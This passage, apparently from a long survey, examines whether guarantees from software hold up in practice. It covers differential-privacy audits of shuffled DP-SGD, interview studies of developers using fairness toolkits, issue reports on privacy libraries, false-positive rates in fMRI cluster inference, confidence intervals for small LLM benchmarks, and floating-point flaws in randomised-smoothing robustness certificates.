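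Suppose the attacker guesses that the target is present if any noisy total is above −95.75. With the target, the noise has to add 2.25, or 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about 3.4 times in a million. With the blank, it has to add 3.25, or 6.5 standard deviations, which happens about 4 times in 100 billion. The other 9,999 batches would need 8.5 standard deviations, so they practically never trigger the guess. With these figures, the audit formula gives a ratio of about 60,000 and an ε of about 11.

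Poisson sampling removes this clue because the placement of other examples doesn't depend on the target, so leaving the target out creates no gap. In the worst case for this method, all 10,000 batches look alike without the target, and noise in any of them can cause a false alarm. With an equally strict threshold, false alarms become 10,000 times as likely, at about 4 in 10 million, and the ratio falls to about 7.

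Theorists have only bounds on ε for shuffled training. A developer who has already trained a model this way can safely report the ε for batches in a fixed order, because shuffling never makes privacy worse than that. In this example, the developer would have to report 11 instead of 2.

### Auditing shuffled training

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap also appears when training real models. They used 10,000 small pictures of T-shirts and trousers, and set the noise so that ε would be 1.0 under Poisson sampling. Their attacker could see the noisy update after every step and choose the gradients of the target and of one other example in each batch. They measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, where the result is compatible with the claim. The gap also narrowed as the claimed ε grew. With batches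 of 100 and a claimed ε of 4.0, they measured 5.78.

They also tested 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private image classifiers and language models, and found a substantial gap between the claimed and measured ε in two thirds of them. The largest gap was for a language model, where the claimed ε was 3.00 and the measured ε was 12.73. They simulated the batches and the noise with an attacker who controls every gradient, and did not attack the published models.

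Specialists had made these claims too. Two of the auditors, Borja Balle and Jamie Hayes, had co-written the image paper, which disclosed that its training shuffled the data while its reported ε assumed Poisson sampling. Florian Tramèr, who audited backpropagation clipping, had co-written the language-model paper. That paper didn't mention shuffling, but the auditors found it in the code, which used PyTorch's standard data loader.

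Incomplete shuffling leaks more than full shuffling. When a dataset is too large to shuffle all at once, some programs shuffle only within a small buffer. TensorFlow's `shuffle` function does this whenever the buffer is smaller than the dataset. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the auditors measured 0.09 with full shuffling and 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 examples out of 10,000. Other programs form batches first and then shuffle the batches, so examples that start out next to each other stay together. This raised the measured ε to 1.00, ten times the claim. Batching before shuffling only requires swapping two function calls, and 290 of about 11,000 public code files that the auditors found had the calls in this wrong order. Those files were for ordinary training without privacy, but a developer could easily add DP-SGD to one of them.

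### How much the gap matters

The gap is clearest with small batches and strong attackers. When the attacker could choose the target's gradient but not those of the other examples, the measured ε stayed below the claimed value in every setting. Real attackers usually see only the finished model and can't choose any gradients. None of these results shows that shuffling would let an outsider extract someone's data from a published model.

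The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attacker, which is the main reason to prefer it to a list of attacks that have failed so far. A developer who reports ε = 1 for shuffled training is claiming a worst-case proof that doesn't exist. If the developer only means that realistic attacks have failed, they should say so and describe the attacks.

Correct sampling is also more practical than its reputation suggests. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, used Poisson sampling on about 46 million online advertising records. Their program draws the batches in parallel on many machines, pads small batches with dummy examples that have no effect, and trims the rare batch that exceeds a fixed maximum. Trimming slightly changes the method that the proof covers, so they add a tiny amount to δ to account for it.

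With the same noise, models trained with Poisson sampling were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. Shuffling did worse with the extra noise it needs for a strong guarantee. For weak guarantees, with a large ε, it needed less noise than Poisson sampling and did slightly better. Random allocation, a newer alternative, sends each example to one randomly chosen batch in every epoch, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* provides a tight privacy analysis for it. The remaining work is mostly engineering, which a library could handle for its users.

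### Why a low measurement proves little

An audit can disprove a guarantee, but finding no violation doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their mislabelled digit hadn't exposed a leak, another example might have. In the shuffling audit, an auditor who tried only the weakest attack would have found nothing wrong.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on privacy audits. For simple calculations, such as adding noise to one number, audits can measure an ε close to the true one. For DP-SGD with a realistic attacker, audits have achieved this only for logistic regression, a very simple model. The review still says that if an auditor finds no violation, clients "can be assured that the implementation satisfies the DP guarantees" at some level of confidence. That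 follows only if the audit would have caught any violation, and by the review's own findings, most audits of trained models would miss some.

This is harder for large models, because few developers can afford to train one thousands of times. A newer kind of audit needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many extra examples, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and then uses the trained model to guess the result of every toss. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) improved this method and analysed when a single run can be enough. According to the review, its audit of DP-SGD is the best of its kind, but even with a strong attacker it measured an ε of only about 4.5 where the proved ε was 8. If the actual ε is 8, the same audit would pass a program that promised 4.5 but had an actual ε of 8.

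Measurements can also be too high. Some of the papers in the review give no confidence intervals, and others give intervals that are invalid for their methods. A common shortcut is to try many thresholds on the same models and report the one that gives the largest ε. The shuffling audit also used this shortcut, but with a million observations, the shortcut is unlikely to explain why the measured ε was 3.46 when the claimed value was 1.0.

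In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) changed DP-SGD so that it regularly drops the training examples that look most unusual, such as those with very large gradients or apparently wrong labels. They proved that this leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. But in standard audits, where the attacker plants an example and sees only the final model, the measured ε fell to about zero with little loss of accuracy.

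Auditors usually plant mislabelled or otherwise odd examples, which are the kind this filter removes. The researchers checked whether the filter exposed other people's data instead, and found no example as exposed as the planted one had been under ordinary DP-SGD. They accept that either the filtered method leaks less than its proof suggests or existing attacks miss some of the leakage. They propose using the measured ε in addition to the proved one, and call the measured value a "moving target" because a better attack could raise it.

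## Interviews, observed sessions and issue reports from developers

Trials, code inspections and audits can show that a guarantee has failed, but they reveal little about what the developer was thinking or what their employer had asked for. To learn about both, researchers have watched practitioners work, interviewed them, and read the problems they report in public. Most of the observations and interviews have involved fairness toolkits, which require the developer to decide which groups and metrics matter before the software can compute anything.

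### Eleven practitioners and a school dataset

Deng and colleagues asked eleven practitioners to build a model that would help a school decide which pupils needed extra tutoring. The data covered about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and included their grades and details such as sex, address and parents' jobs. The participants had all encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. They first explored the data and trained a model on their own. Then, in an hour-long interview, they tried Fairlearn and AIF360, chose one, and used it to assess and improve their model while thinking aloud.

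Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. "The first thing is, of course, check the sex," one said. Others relied on personal experience. A former teacher worried about the columns for parents' jobs after seeing how parents' education can influence a teacher's view of a child.

Seven of the nine then tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex or address. None of the seven considered whether the remaining columns could stand in for the ones they had dropped. (The paper's lists of participants don't quite match these counts, since one of the seven isn't among the nine.)

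### Why deleting a column does not delete the information

The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches* discusses credit models that give women lower limits even though gender is not an input. It mentions the type of phone a customer owns as a possible proxy for gender, meaning a feature that carries information about it.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans and are equally likely to repay. In the past, loan officers approved 70 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. A developer deletes the sex column from the data but keeps the column for phone type, then trains a model to imitate those decisions. Eighty per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women own phone A.

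Among the 1,000 owners of phone A, the officers approved 560 men and 80 women, or 64 per cent. Among the other 1,000 applicants, they approved 140 men and 320 women, or 46 per cent. If the model approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above half, it approves everyone with phone A and nobody else, so 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women get a loan. This widens the gap between men and women from 30 percentage points under the loan officers to 60.

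Deleting the sex column helped a little, because a model with access to each applicant's sex would have approved every man and no women. But the developer who deleted it probably thinks there is no gap left between men and women.

The developer could delete the phone column too, but weaker proxies can together still reveal a person's sex. If fifteen columns each predict sex correctly only 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is correct 89 per cent of the time, even though no single column looks suspicious. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* calls it practically impossible to identify every proxy, especially in data with many columns.

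Removing a sensitive feature can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls are often absent from school, and 60 of the boys but only 20 of the girls will fail. A model that includes sex as a feature gives each of these boys a 60 per cent risk of failing, so a school that tutors everyone above 50 per cent will help them. Without that feature, the model gives all 200 pupils a 40 per cent risk, and the school tutors none of them, including the 60 boys who needed it.

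The developer also needs the column to check the result, because Fairlearn and AIF360 compare groups and need each person's group as input. A team can leave sex out of the training data and keep it for testing, but if the team deletes it from the entire dataset, they can no longer measure the gap they were trying to close.

### Changing the problem to fit the tool

Before they saw the toolkits, seven of the eleven participants set up the tutoring task as a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number such as a grade. Five of the seven switched to classification, in which the model picks a category, once they realised that both toolkits supported it better. One chose the type of classifier used in Fairlearn's example notebook because that made the notebook easier to follow. Only two participants in the whole study objected to letting the software determine the form of the problem.

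The participants switched from regression to classification to suit the toolkit, and a classification metric can miss an error that a regression analysis would find. A yes-or-no model may still suit a school, which has to decide whether to tutor each pupil.

For example, a model might overestimate the grades of all 100 pupils from poor families by one point on a 20-point scale. If the school tutors everyone with a predicted grade below 10, the error only harms pupils whose true grade is between 9 and 10. If there are five of them, a classification metric counts five wrong decisions, while a regression analysis would show that the model is wrong about all 100. Next year the school might hire more tutors and raise the cutoff to 12. If 20 of the 100 pupils have true grades between 11 and 12, the same error would leave those 20 without tutoring, and the first year's fairness score did not reveal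 this risk.

### Copied examples and the fastest solution

Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' tutorials and documentation. Only one tried to reason through what a particular metric or choice of sensitive feature would mean for the pupils. Programmers often copy examples without harm, but an example in a fairness toolkit uses groups and metrics that someone else chose for a different dataset. The code still runs after developers swap in their own data, so nothing prompts them to reconsider those choices.

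The interviews took place under time pressure, which may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. Deng and colleagues found some support for this in an online survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section. Of the 24 who answered the final question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Of 31 respondents, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. Only 21 people finished the whole survey, so the answers probably come from those who care most about the subject.

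The toolkits also taught people about fairness. When asked why they might explore one, 32 of 39 survey respondents chose learning about fairness concepts, and 27 chose learning the usual process for dealing with fairness. One participant, whose employer offered few ways to learn about fairness, liked AIF360 for its overview of current techniques and its list of references. Participants also knew they needed help, and several wanted to show their analysis to experts in education or law before going further, but no such experts were available in the session.

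One participant felt uncomfortable with Fairlearn because they couldn't see what it was doing to the data, but felt much better after seeing its dashboard of charts. The charts made differences between groups easier to spot, but could not show whether these were the right groups to compare.

The study had eleven participants, so it is better evidence that these mistakes occur than of how common they are. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the share of practitioners who would remove the sensitive feature could be anywhere between 31 and 89 per cent. But the researchers found them through personal contacts, and 41 people had originally responded.

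### Reflection and box-ticking

In a larger study, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested whether toolkits make people think. They interviewed 30 practitioners who were planning a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness methods, so after the hospital task they took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then planned a second model, which predicted how much medical care people would use.

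Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed how their model's output could be unfair, compared metrics, and considered remedies. One said the tutorial had shown them that "there's bias everywhere". Experienced users valued the toolkits for other reasons, such as saving time and giving them something to show colleagues who don't code.

Some of the tutorial's apparent effect may have come from the interviews. The interviewers asked many questions about possible harms, and one newcomer said the discussion had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. Another understood the problem of proxies only after an interviewer brought it up. The study had no comparison group of newcomers who did both tasks without the tutorial, so the effect of the software can't be separated from the effect of the interviewers' questions.

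Many participants used the toolkits uncritically. They computed every available metric without considering what each one meant, or declared a model acceptable once certain numbers, often picked arbitrarily, reached a certain level. Six of the ten newcomers to fairness work did this, compared with four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. Experience seems to help, although chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the newcomers and the most experienced group about 6 per cent of the time.

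According to the study's supplementary material, 11 of the 30 participants used all the available metrics. One reasoned that fairness matters in a hospital, so the model should be tested on every group metric in Fairlearn. Some of these metrics conflict mathematically, so a developer who runs them all still has to choose between them, but does so after seeing which ones the model passes.

Several experienced participants had seen this happen. "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox," one told Balayn and colleagues, but another thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was making people realise how difficult fairness is. The same software can have both effects, and which one it has seems to depend partly on how people learned to use it. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Half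 of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code, and 70 per cent of the newcomers, looked at all the metrics without thinking about their meaning. People who seek out such discussions may have been more critical to begin with.

### Mistakes before the toolkit starts

Agathe Balayn's doctoral dissertation, *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (2023), analyses the same interviews in more detail. It reports that three of the 30 developers proposed simply dropping the sensitive feature. That is a much smaller share than the seven of eleven in the tutoring study, probably because two thirds of the 30 had used a fairness toolkit before.

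Other misconceptions were more common. Nine of the 30 believed that a dataset that represents the real world will always produce a fair model. This is false when the data reflects past discrimination, as in the loan example. Some developers removed small groups from the data to get equal results among the remaining groups. This improves the fairness score, but the model may still make decisions about people in the removed groups without having been trained on any data about them.

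The researchers had also planted problems in the data. In the second dataset, about a fifth of the records had no value for weight, and most of these belonged to women. Deleting incomplete records is a routine way to clean data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, half of them women's, and 200 are incomplete, including 180 women's. Deleting the incomplete records reduces women's share to 40 per cent. A toolkit that receives only the cleaned data can't report that these records are missing. For each kind of cleaning or preparation, at most three of the 30 developers recognised that it could cause harm.

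Sometimes the remedy lies outside the model. One developer described a system in Southern California that allocated poverty benefits and rejected Hispanic applicants at higher rates. Many of these applicants weren't fluent in English and had trouble with the form. The developer's solution was to offer it in Spanish. A fairness metric might have revealed the gap in rejection rates, but it couldn't have identified this remedy.

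*Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) also reports misconceptions and questionable practices among 30 interviewed developers, and finds no standard approach to harm. It appears to use the same interviews from 2022, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### What employers ask for

Interviews are most useful for finding pressures that leave no trace in the code. Many of the developers who spoke to Balayn and colleagues said that their organisation set no requirements about harm. Several worked on fairness tools or training as volunteers within their own companies. Some thought developers were responsible, because they understand the system best, while others thought responsibility lay with managers or an ethics committee. In practice, whoever had requested the model usually made the final decision to deploy it.

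Developers may also reject a method because of how it would look to the public. Some fairness algorithms change a model's decisions after the model has made them, for example by turning some rejections into approvals. One developer thought a company could never admit to this because it would sound like adding bias on purpose, and asked, "how would society react to it?" Someone who only reads the code may think that a developer who avoids these algorithms for this reason doesn't know about them.

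Demand from stakeholders can lead developers to test for fairness. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said it influenced whether they tested at all. If so, a customer or regulator who asks for a fairness score will probably get one, but a developer looking for the fastest solution has little reason to check whether it is the right score.

Companies are cautious about discussing such problems. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) was an earlier study of 35 practitioners in 25 product teams at ten companies. The researchers contacted teams whose products had been in the news for unfair behaviour. To ease people's concerns, they had to promise not to link findings to particular individuals, teams or companies. The companies with the most to hide may still have declined to take part.

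### Public code and newer tools

Researchers can study toolkit use without relying on volunteers by examining public code. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examines 204 GitHub projects that use at least one of 13 fairness libraries. The researchers started with 1,885 candidates and excluded the rest, including some that only mentioned a library in a comment or imported one without calling it. Many of the 204 projects are for learning, but others deal with sensitive decisions in law, business and health care.

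Das and colleagues also read 989 issue reports and 3,223 comments about the libraries. Users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation, asked which method to use, and didn't know how to check the result of a remedy. These findings agree with the interviews and come from people working on their own projects.

One code sample in the paper contains what looks like a mistake that the paper doesn't mention. The programmer uses AIF360 to calculate the "disparate impact" ratio between two groups' selection rates, then subtracts 0.5 and takes the absolute value, as if to measure the distance from a perfect score. But equal selection rates give a ratio of 1, and therefore a distance of 0.5, while selecting the disadvantaged group half as often gives a distance of zero. The printed lines don't show how the programmer used the result. If they looked for the model with the smallest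 distance, they would have preferred one that selects the disadvantaged group half as often.

Newer tools let people build models without writing code, which brings in users with even less training. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, added short ethical prompts to such a tool and concluded that well-timed feedback can reduce bias. They say the harm arises when users include sensitive attributes. A prompt based on that idea could encourage people to delete the sensitive column and do nothing else, as seven participants in the tutoring study did without any prompt.

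Researchers know less about developers who build on language models and other pre-trained models. The observed sessions with fairness toolkits took place in 2022 or earlier. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) studied how developers deal with problems such as biased outputs from pre-trained models, and described the question as unexplored. These developers can rarely use the old false remedy of deleting the sex column. A developer who asks a language model to rank CVs has no such column, but names, pronouns and memberships in the text can still indicate an applicant's sex.

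### Two thousand reports about privacy libraries

Mahankali and Hallett's study of 2,021 GitHub issues is the largest collection of developers' own accounts of differential privacy. They collected the reports from January 2020 to March 2025 and sorted them into 14 categories. Misuse of the programming interface was the most common category, at 31.5 per cent, followed by requests for example code, at 16.7 per cent. Two researchers checked each other's categorisation on a sample and mostly agreed.

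The headline figure depends heavily on one project. PySyft, a general framework for privacy-preserving machine learning, accounts for 1,387 of the issues.

| Project | Issues | Coded as misuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySyft | 1,387 | 537 | 38.7% |
| OpenDP | 469 | 66 | 14.1% |
| PyDP | 99 | 16 | 16.2% |
| Google's library | 35 | 8 | 22.9% |
| Diffprivlib | 31 | 10 | 32.3% |
| All five | 2,021 | 637 | 31.5% |

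Without PySyft, the share of issues involving misuse falls to 100 of 634, or 15.8 per cent. This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that developers misuse privacy libraries much more often than cryptography libraries. Mahankali and Hallett base that conclusion on a comparison with an earlier analysis of questions about cryptography libraries, where misuse made up 14.2 per cent, and the difference almost disappears when PySyft is excluded. Diffprivlib's high share is based on only 31 issues, so each one moves it by about three percentage points.

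The category is also broader than its name suggests. One of the paper's examples of misuse is a function in Google's library that fails when ε is exactly zero. Another is a sum over a large dataset that overflows and returns the lower limit. That overflow is the library's fault and resembles the one Casacuberta and colleagues later studied. A third is a user who asked for an attribute that didn't exist and got an error message. These are real problems, but none shows that anyone released data with a broken guarantee.

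Only 19 issues, or 0.9 per cent, were mainly about choosing ε, δ, sensitivity or the privacy budget. In the controlled trials, by contrast, Diffprivlib users most often broke the guarantee when setting the sensitivity or the limits. Mahankali and Hallett warn that GitHub users tend to report specific, fixable problems and ask general questions elsewhere. Maintainers also open many of the issues themselves.

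Issue reports are better evidence of what frustrates people. OpenDP users working in Python received error messages written in terms of Rust, the library's underlying language, and one message referred to a function they weren't using. The 338 requests for example code suggest that developers want something to copy, as the practitioners with the school dataset did. They may also copy a bad example, such as the Diffprivlib one that silences the privacy warning, so library authors need to be careful with the examples they provide.

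### Errors that nobody reports

Developers who don't notice an error, like the six Diffprivlib users in the restaurant trial, can't report it. Specialists found most of the privacy faults described in earlier sections by deliberately looking for them.

Issue counts can be a misleading measure of how easy a library is to use correctly. OpenDP has 15 times as many issues as Diffprivlib, although everyone in the trials who finished a calculation in OpenDP got it right. OpenDP's strictness is probably one reason, since users have more cause to file an issue when a library stops with an error. A project that replaced its error messages with silent guesses might receive fewer reports and so appear easier to use correctly.

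Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 637 misuse reports either, because nobody knows how many projects call these libraries. The interviews have a similar limit, since the participants worked on data that the researchers supplied, and nobody inspected the systems they had built for their employers. Das and colleagues did examine real projects, but they studied where and how programmers used the libraries, not whether the results were correct. Someone could rerun the projects with public data among the 204 they identified and count how many produce the wrong number.

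## Stated confidence levels checked against real error rates

Researchers can measure how often a statistical tool is wrong by running it many times on data for which they know the right answer. The best-documented case comes from brain imaging, where thousands of published studies relied on a few software packages before anyone checked the packages' stated error rate on a large scale with real data.

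### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. To find regions that respond to a task, researchers often use cluster inference. The software keeps every voxel that passes a first threshold, such as p = 0.01, groups neighbouring ones into clusters, and reports those larger than chance would usually produce. The nominal error rate is usually 5 per cent, so if the task has no effect, at most one study in twenty should report any cluster.

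Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this claim on the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took public scans of healthy people resting in the scanner and invented timings for a task that nobody had performed. They drew random groups and looked for brain activity linked to the imaginary task, or for differences between two groups, so every cluster they found was a false positive. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in total.

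According to a summary in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017), by AFNI's developers Cox, Chen and colleagues, most of the packages' standard methods found a false cluster in 15 to 40 per cent of analyses with a first threshold of p = 0.01, and usually in 5 to 15 per cent with p = 0.001. The worst single result was 70 per cent. One of FSL's methods had much lower rates. Testing each voxel separately kept errors below 5 per cent, but researchers seldom do this because it misses many real effects.

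The main cause was the packages' assumption that the correlation in noise between voxels falls with distance along a bell curve. In real scans, it falls more slowly at long distances. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 at 5 millimetres, it drops to 0.002 at 15 millimetres on a bell curve, but only to 0.125 if it halves every 5 millimetres. Noise that stays correlated over longer distances forms larger clusters, which the software then wrongly reports as brain activity. The error matters most at the looser threshold, because that threshold produces larger clusters.

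Choosing a stricter error rate reduced false positives by much less than the software's stated rates implied. In a follow-up study, *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) ran 18,000 analyses with one of FSL's methods and compared different nominal error rates. Moving from 5 per cent to 1 per cent should cut false positives by four fifths, but it cut them by less than a third.

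Permutation tests avoid the assumption about the noise. To compare two groups, the software shuffles people between them thousands of times and records the largest clusters that appear by chance. This kept the error rate close to 5 per cent. For a single group, the software flips the signs of people's results, and the error rate reached 40 per cent in the worst case. The 2018 study traced that problem largely to artefacts in the scans, such as signals from large veins.

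Many researchers instead used a rule of thumb, accepting any cluster of at least ten voxels that passed p = 0.001. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, tested this rule. With nearly all the methods tested, the rule produced a false cluster in 50 to 90 per cent of analyses.

### A bug, a correction and a dispute

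AFNI also had a bug that went unnoticed for 15 years. One of its programs simulates noise to estimate how large clusters can get by chance. When it smoothed this noise, it treated everything outside the simulated volume as zeros, which made the minimum size for a significant cluster slightly too low. The developers fixed the bug in May 2015, in a change they labeled "MINOR", after Eklund and colleagues reported it.

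Most of the excess false positives came from the assumption about noise, although some headlines suggested that the bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research. In one example from the original study, fixing the bug lowered the false positive rate from 31.0 to 27.1 per cent at the looser threshold and from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent at the stricter one. Both corrected rates were still well above the 5 per cent target.

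The study itself contributed to the alarm by stating that its results questioned the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the entire literature. The journal at first declined to print a correction, but later changed the wording to "a number of fMRI studies". In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Thomas Nichols, one of the three researchers, estimated how many papers had used cluster inference with a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. He multiplied 40,000 by the shares that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters and chose such a threshold:

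40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

He rounded this to 3,500. By the same method, about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which is arguably a bigger problem. The 2018 follow-up estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers used the problematic setting. Many of these papers' findings may still be true, because a strong effect would also pass a correct test.

AFNI's developers objected to the emphasis on 70 per cent, the worst result from more than 3,000 combinations of settings. They pointed out that, by the same standard, the permutation test had an error rate of "up to 40%". In a reply published alongside a letter by Brown and Behrmann, in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Eklund and colleagues agreed that the 70 per cent figure had given too pessimistic a view. Even so, typical error rates at the looser threshold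 were several times the nominal 5 per cent.

*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) replied on behalf of SPM that cluster inference fails only at loose thresholds, and that this was already well known. SPM's developers had some grounds for saying this, since its default threshold was the stricter 0.001. But many users did not know this. FSL's default was 0.01, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that only about 23 per cent of the FSL studies it covered used 0.001 or stricter, even though several publications had recommended it.

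Easy software defaults had let people run an analysis without knowing what it assumed. Brown and Behrmann argued that scientists are still responsible for validating their findings, however easy the software is to use. That is reasonable for a laboratory with a statistician, but few users could have run a test as large as the one by Eklund and colleagues, which was possible because hundreds of scans and the packages' code were public. AFNI has since added a noise model with a longer tail and a permutation test, and all three packages now support permutation tests for groups.

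### Thirty right answers out of thirty

A stated confidence level can also fail in a much simpler calculation, the margin of error on a test score. Developers of language models often report the percentage of benchmark questions a model answers correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from this formula:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

Here p̂ is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula works poorly with fewer than a few hundred questions.

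If a model answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, p̂ is 1 and the term under the square root is zero. The 95 per cent interval then runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for error after only 30 questions. With one wrong answer, the interval would run from 90 to 103 per cent, which includes impossible scores.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, gives a sensible answer. A model with true accuracy p gets all 30 questions right with probability p³⁰. This probability falls to 2.5 per cent when p is 0.884, so the interval runs from about 88 to 100 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent would still get a perfect score on 21 per cent of such tests.

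Confidence intervals from the usual formula often miss the true accuracy of good models. If a model's true accuracy is 95 per cent, a 95 per cent confidence interval contains that figure on only 78 per cent of 30-question tests. With 100 questions, the share rises to 88 per cent.

Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating a total of 80,000 sets of results from tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. That figure averages over models with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so it overstates how well the formula works for models with accuracies near 100 per cent.

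Small tests are common because difficult questions are expensive to write and check. The paper lists as examples a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine-learning contests. FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A developer who reports a score for each category therefore uses very small samples, even if the whole benchmark is large.

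Related questions also make the interval too narrow. Suppose a reading test has ten passages with ten questions each, and a model either understands a passage and gets all ten questions right or misunderstands it and gets them all wrong. The 100 answers then contain only as much information as ten, so the interval should be about three times as wide. In the simulations, a standard adjustment for grouped questions still gave intervals that were too narrow when the sample was small.

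For independent questions, this is easy to fix. SciPy, a widely used Python package, offers both the exact interval and the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower and has coverage close to the stated level. The researchers also recommend Bayesian intervals and published a small library for computing them. Their main simulations somewhat favour this method because they draw the true accuracies from the uniform distribution it assumes. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual formula.

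### Robustness certificates

An alteration too small for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a given size can change the classifier's answer for a particular image.

Randomised smoothing is a popular way to produce these certificates. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, which is above one half. The winning answer then stays the same for any alteration smaller than

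radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. Altering the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, and a shift of 1.28 standard deviations can at worst reduce the winning class's share from 90 per cent to 50. Any smaller shift leaves it with a majority. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which usually range from 0 to 1.

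Developers have to estimate p from a sample. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the standard practice is to use 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying it wrongly. Each certificate therefore has 99.9 per cent confidence, but a developer who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates and can't tell which ones they are.

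A developer who wants 99.9 per cent confidence in all 10,000 certificates together can allow each one an error chance of one in ten million. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, this stricter limit reduces the certified radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, a loss of only about 6 per cent.

The ten false certificates may also occur together. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that a developer can save time by generating the noise once and reusing it for every image. Each certificate is still valid at 99.9 per cent confidence, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky batch of noise could make many certificates false, while most batches would make few or none false.

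### Certificates that rounding can break

The smoothing theorem, like the proof of the Laplace mechanism, assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein built a one-line classifier to show how this assumption can fail on a real computer. It subtracts 210/255 from a number, adds the same amount back and checks whether the result equals the original number, as it always would with exact arithmetic.

Computer rounding changes some numbers during this calculation, but almost never a number produced by adding noise to 210/255. Nearly all noisy copies of 210/255 therefore pass the check, while only 46 per cent of noisy copies of 0 do. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but 0 is only 0.82 away and has a different majority answer.

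The same method also worked on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The classifier received a certified radius of 3 for every image, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew a regulator's test images could use this method to fake its certificates.

Ordinary classifiers seem much less affected. Repairing the arithmetic and certifying an existing model again hardly changed the results. At one noise setting, the share of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5 went from 60.2 to 60.0 per cent. The repair rounds the noisy pixels to a fixed grid and draws them directly from the exact probabilities for that grid. It took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image when every image got the same noise, compared with 9.82 for the standard method, and 31.7 seconds when each image got fresh noise.

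Rounding errors have also broken other kinds of certificates, on models that were not designed to fail. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples just inside the certified radius for up to 23 per cent of images with a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, and for up to 15 per cent with a neural network certified by a prominent verification tool. These rates apply when the size of the alteration is also measured with ordinary computer arithmetic. With a stricter measurement, the rates were lower but still above zero.

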